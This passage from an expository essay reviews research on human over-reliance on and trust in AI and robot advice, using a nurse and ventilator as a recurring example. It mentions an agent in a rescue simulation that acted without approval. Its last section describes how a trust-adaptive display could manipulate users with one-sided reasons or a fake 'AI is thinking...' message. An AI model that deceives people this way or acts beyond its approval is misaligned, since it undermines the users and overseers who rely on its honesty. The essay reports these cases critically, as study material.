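Other experiments have found that giving people more information can also slow their decisions. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), a robot inspected simulated buildings and advised people whether to search them in light or heavy armour. A search took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy, but anyone in light armour who met gunmen lost another 20 seconds. Half the buildings contained gunmen, and the robot was right 70% of the time. People saw its advice alone, its advice with a sensor reading, or its advice with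 the reading and seven thermal images from inside the building. They made the best decisions with the images, but also took the longest to decide.

The images made light armour worthwhile because people could see for themselves that a building was empty. When the robot recommended light armour, there was still a 30% chance of gunmen, so following the advice took an average of 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds, while heavy armour always took 7. Someone who saw only the advice would therefore have done better to wear heavy armour every time, although the participants didn't know how often the robot was wrong. The images supplied evidence about the building, whereas a better account of the robot's reasoning might only have made bad advice more convincing.

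### Explanations and sources

An explanation gives the machine's reasons for a particular answer. It can help people catch mistakes when a bad answer comes with bad reasons, but language models can write fluent reasons for almost anything, so their explanations may not reveal a mistake.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with 308 people, who answered questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no, with the help of a model that was right half the time. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers tended to look plausible. They produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was.

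| What came with the model's answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and may have slightly increased agreement with right ones. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of those that models provide. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source.

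Some explanations contained contradictions that hinted the answer was wrong. One answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the population figures in its explanation came to about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. People will presumably lose this clue as models become more coherent.

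Explanations can still be worth including. Based on the figures in the table, people would get the most answers right with sources alone if the model were right less than about 57% of the time, and with sources and an explanation if it were right more often. With a good model, an explanation can raise people's average accuracy even if it makes them more credulous, but such an explanation is a poor choice where one wrong answer could kill someone.

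Sources also take time. When the model gave no explanation, sources added about 11 seconds to a question if the model was right and 30 seconds if it was wrong. If a model were wrong once in ten questions and people behaved as they did here, sources would add 22 minutes to 100 questions and people would accept one fewer wrong answer. They would also accept five or six more right ones, if that part of the effect is real. Each extra correct answer would then take between three and 22 minutes, which is a short time for a diagnosis but a long time for a quiz.

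### Deciding before seeing the advice

People can also record their own answer before seeing the machine's advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this method and two similar ones, one that made people wait for the advice and one that made them ask for it. As a group, the three methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

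Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who first recorded a provisional answer agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not make them slower.

*First Impressions* (2026) offers similar evidence, although it studied AI summaries of product reviews. It found that the summaries swayed people most when shown before the reviews. People who had read the reviews first often did not change their opinion.

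Deciding first therefore gives the person more influence and the machine less, which is good only if the person's judgment deserved more weight. The radiologists who read knee scans in the studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed also decided first, and they then stuck to their right and wrong answers almost equally. Deciding first is still useful because it records what the nurse thought before the ventilator influenced her. A hospital needs that record to find out which cases the nurse judges better and which the ventilator does.

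### Training with deliberate failures

Most operators rarely see a reliable machine fail, so trainers can make it fail on purpose. In the best-known test, published by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in 2008, 24 students ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all of them that the aid could be wrong, but only half saw it give wrong diagnoses during training.

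Students who had seen the machine fail later checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis than students who had only heard about failures, though still not all of it. Seeing the failures did not clearly stop them from following a wrong diagnosis, but 24 students were too few to show a modest effect on such a rare mistake.

Failure training could also cause under-trust. If a ventilator fails once in 1,000 decisions but three times in a 20-decision training session, a nurse who judges by the session will expect failures 150 times as often as they occur. Trainers should probably tell her the true rate and use the session to teach her what a failure looks like. The training takes time away from the ward, but unlike a pause or a second reading, it doesn't slow down every later decision.

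### Letting people adjust the output

In 2018 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported a simple remedy for the algorithm aversion they had found earlier. In one experiment, people could use either their own forecasts of students' test scores or a model's. Just under half chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. About 70% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and nearly as many did when they could adjust it by only two.

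People seemed to want some control over the model but to care little about how much they got. Those who could adjust the model also made better forecasts on average, because more of them used it.

A ventilator could let the nurse slightly adjust each recommended pressure. This might persuade a sceptical nurse to use a reliable machine, but it would do little to help a nurse who trusts a faulty one too much. If a faulty sensor made the recommendation 15 units too high and the nurse could lower it by only two, it would still be 13 units too high, so she would also need a way to reject it.

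### Apologies, promises and reduced autonomy

Designers have programmed robots to respond to their own mistakes as a person might. In 2023 Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert published an experiment in which a robot co-worker made repeated mistakes and responded to each with an apology, a denial, an explanation of what went wrong or a promise to be more careful. None of these fully restored people's view of the robot's trustworthiness. Denials were the least effective, and the other three worked about equally well.

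A machine's promise to do better might be more convincing if the machine also gave up some autonomy. *Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft, tested this with 30 people who led a simulated rescue mission. About a third of the way through, a software agent began to act without their approval. It then promised to do better, and for half the participants it also reduced its own autonomy and let them restrict its work with another agent. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. With about 15 people in each, the experiment would probably have missed any difference smaller than about one standard deviation. It also had no comparison group without a promise.

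Lower trust may be appropriate after a mistake, although all this research treats higher trust as the goal. De Visser and colleagues pair trust repair with "dampening", which means lowering people's expectations of a machine they trust too much. An apology from a ventilator whose sensor is still broken would do harm by encouraging the nurse to trust it. Reducing the ventilator's autonomy protects the patient regardless of how it affects the nurse's attitude. If the ventilator returns to asking for approval, she can check each of its next 20 suggestions before it reaches the patient. She has to review all 20, but they give her better evidence than a promise would.

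### Machines that ask when unsure

So far the operator has done most of the adjusting. A machine can do some of it by asking her a question when it lacks information, as many AI assistants now do. This should improve its answers, but it may also make people less careful.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or buying a smart lock. Each task set three firm requirements, such as having the lock installed within a week. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would rather install the lock themselves. Each person received three answers, two of which broke a requirement.

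People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the assistant's answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones, although their general trust in the assistant was no higher. They were most likely to miss mistakes in the part of the decision that a question had covered. If a ventilator asks a nurse whether the patient has asthma, she may assume it has accounted for everything related to his asthma. Zheng and colleagues made the assistant's answers follow people's stated preferences even where this broke a requirement, which probably made the mistakes harder to notice.

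### Displays that respond to the operator's trust

A more ambitious machine would estimate how far its operator trusts it and change what it shows her. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested a control loop of this kind on science questions and on medical diagnoses made by doctors. Each person worked through 30 problems, and for each one:

1. The person answered alone.
2. The AI gave its answer and its confidence. If the person's last trust rating was below 5 out of 10, it added reasons why its answer might be right. If the rating was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. In between, it added nothing.
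3. The person made a final decision.
4. The person learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI again, which determined what they would see on the next problem.

Without this help, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. Adding reasons mostly reduced both mistakes. Showing reasons all the time worked less well, and always showing supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate. A ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced over-reliance when trust was high.

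The researchers then tried the loop with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each group. When trust was low or high, people made the right decision 67.8% of the time with the loop and 58.4% without it. With the loop, they accepted 42.4% of wrong advice when trust was high, compared with 56.4% without it, and rejected 44.4% of right advice when trust was low, compared with 65.1%. These are large effects for a simple rule. But the reasons shown earlier may have changed which people reached low or high trust, so the groups may not have been entirely comparable.

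The fixed thresholds are also crude, because whether a rating of 9 is over-trust depends on how well the machine performs. A better loop would compare the rating with the machine's record.

In practice, few nurses would rate their trust after every suggestion, and the correct answer may never be known. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the history of right and wrong answers instead. Estimates from the best of their five methods correlated at only 0.51 with people's own ratings. None of the methods was good at finding moments of very high or low trust. A method that caught half of these moments would have raised about as many false alarms as true ones, so it would often have given reasons to doubt the machine to people who already distrusted it.

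Akash and colleagues built a loop that adjusts how much information to display without needing ratings. It estimates trust from whether people follow the robot's advice and workload from how long they take. Decision quality and speed both fell between the results of always showing the images and always showing the advice alone. A designer can choose the balance between quality and speed, but always showing the sensor reading without the images would have been a simpler way to get a similar compromise.

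In the fitted model, a person with high trust accepts the advice 97.9% of the time and a person with low trust rejects it 99.7% of the time, so "trust" means little more than agreement. Someone who rejects the advice because the images show it is wrong counts as distrustful.

The same difficulty would affect a machine that used artificial trust to decide what to do, because it would keep changing what it was measuring. Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* that the machine's decisions, and how it communicates them, change the person's trust and therefore her behaviour.

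### Managing trust and manipulating it

A system that can lower excessive trust can also raise trust that it doesn't deserve. Suppose a manufacturer earns more when nurses leave the ventilator on automatic. It could set the system to show reassuring reasons whenever it infers that a nurse's trust has fallen, and never to show reasons for doubt. The nurse would then get a one-sided picture, even if every statement on the display were true.

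The loop that Srinivasan and Thomason tested already selects reasons in this way, though for a better purpose. Another of their remedies went further by showing "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds when trust was low, although the AI was doing no extra reasoning. This didn't improve decisions, and any improvement would have come from deceiving people.

Srinivasan and Thomason reject manipulation and recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust. That seems the least a designer should do, but they did not test whether the system's adjustments still work when users know what triggers them. A nurse who knows that the system expresses doubt only when she seems too trusting may learn to dismiss it.

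Designers could reduce the danger by judging the loop on the quality of decisions and never on the level of trust. They could also let the nurse open the reasons for and against at any time, so that the loop only chooses which ones she sees first. A hospital would need a record of what the display showed and why, because a manufacturer could change the thresholds in an update without anyone on the ward noticing. The therapist can do something simpler when he thinks the nurse is relying on him too much, which is to ask her to check this one herself and explain why he is asking.
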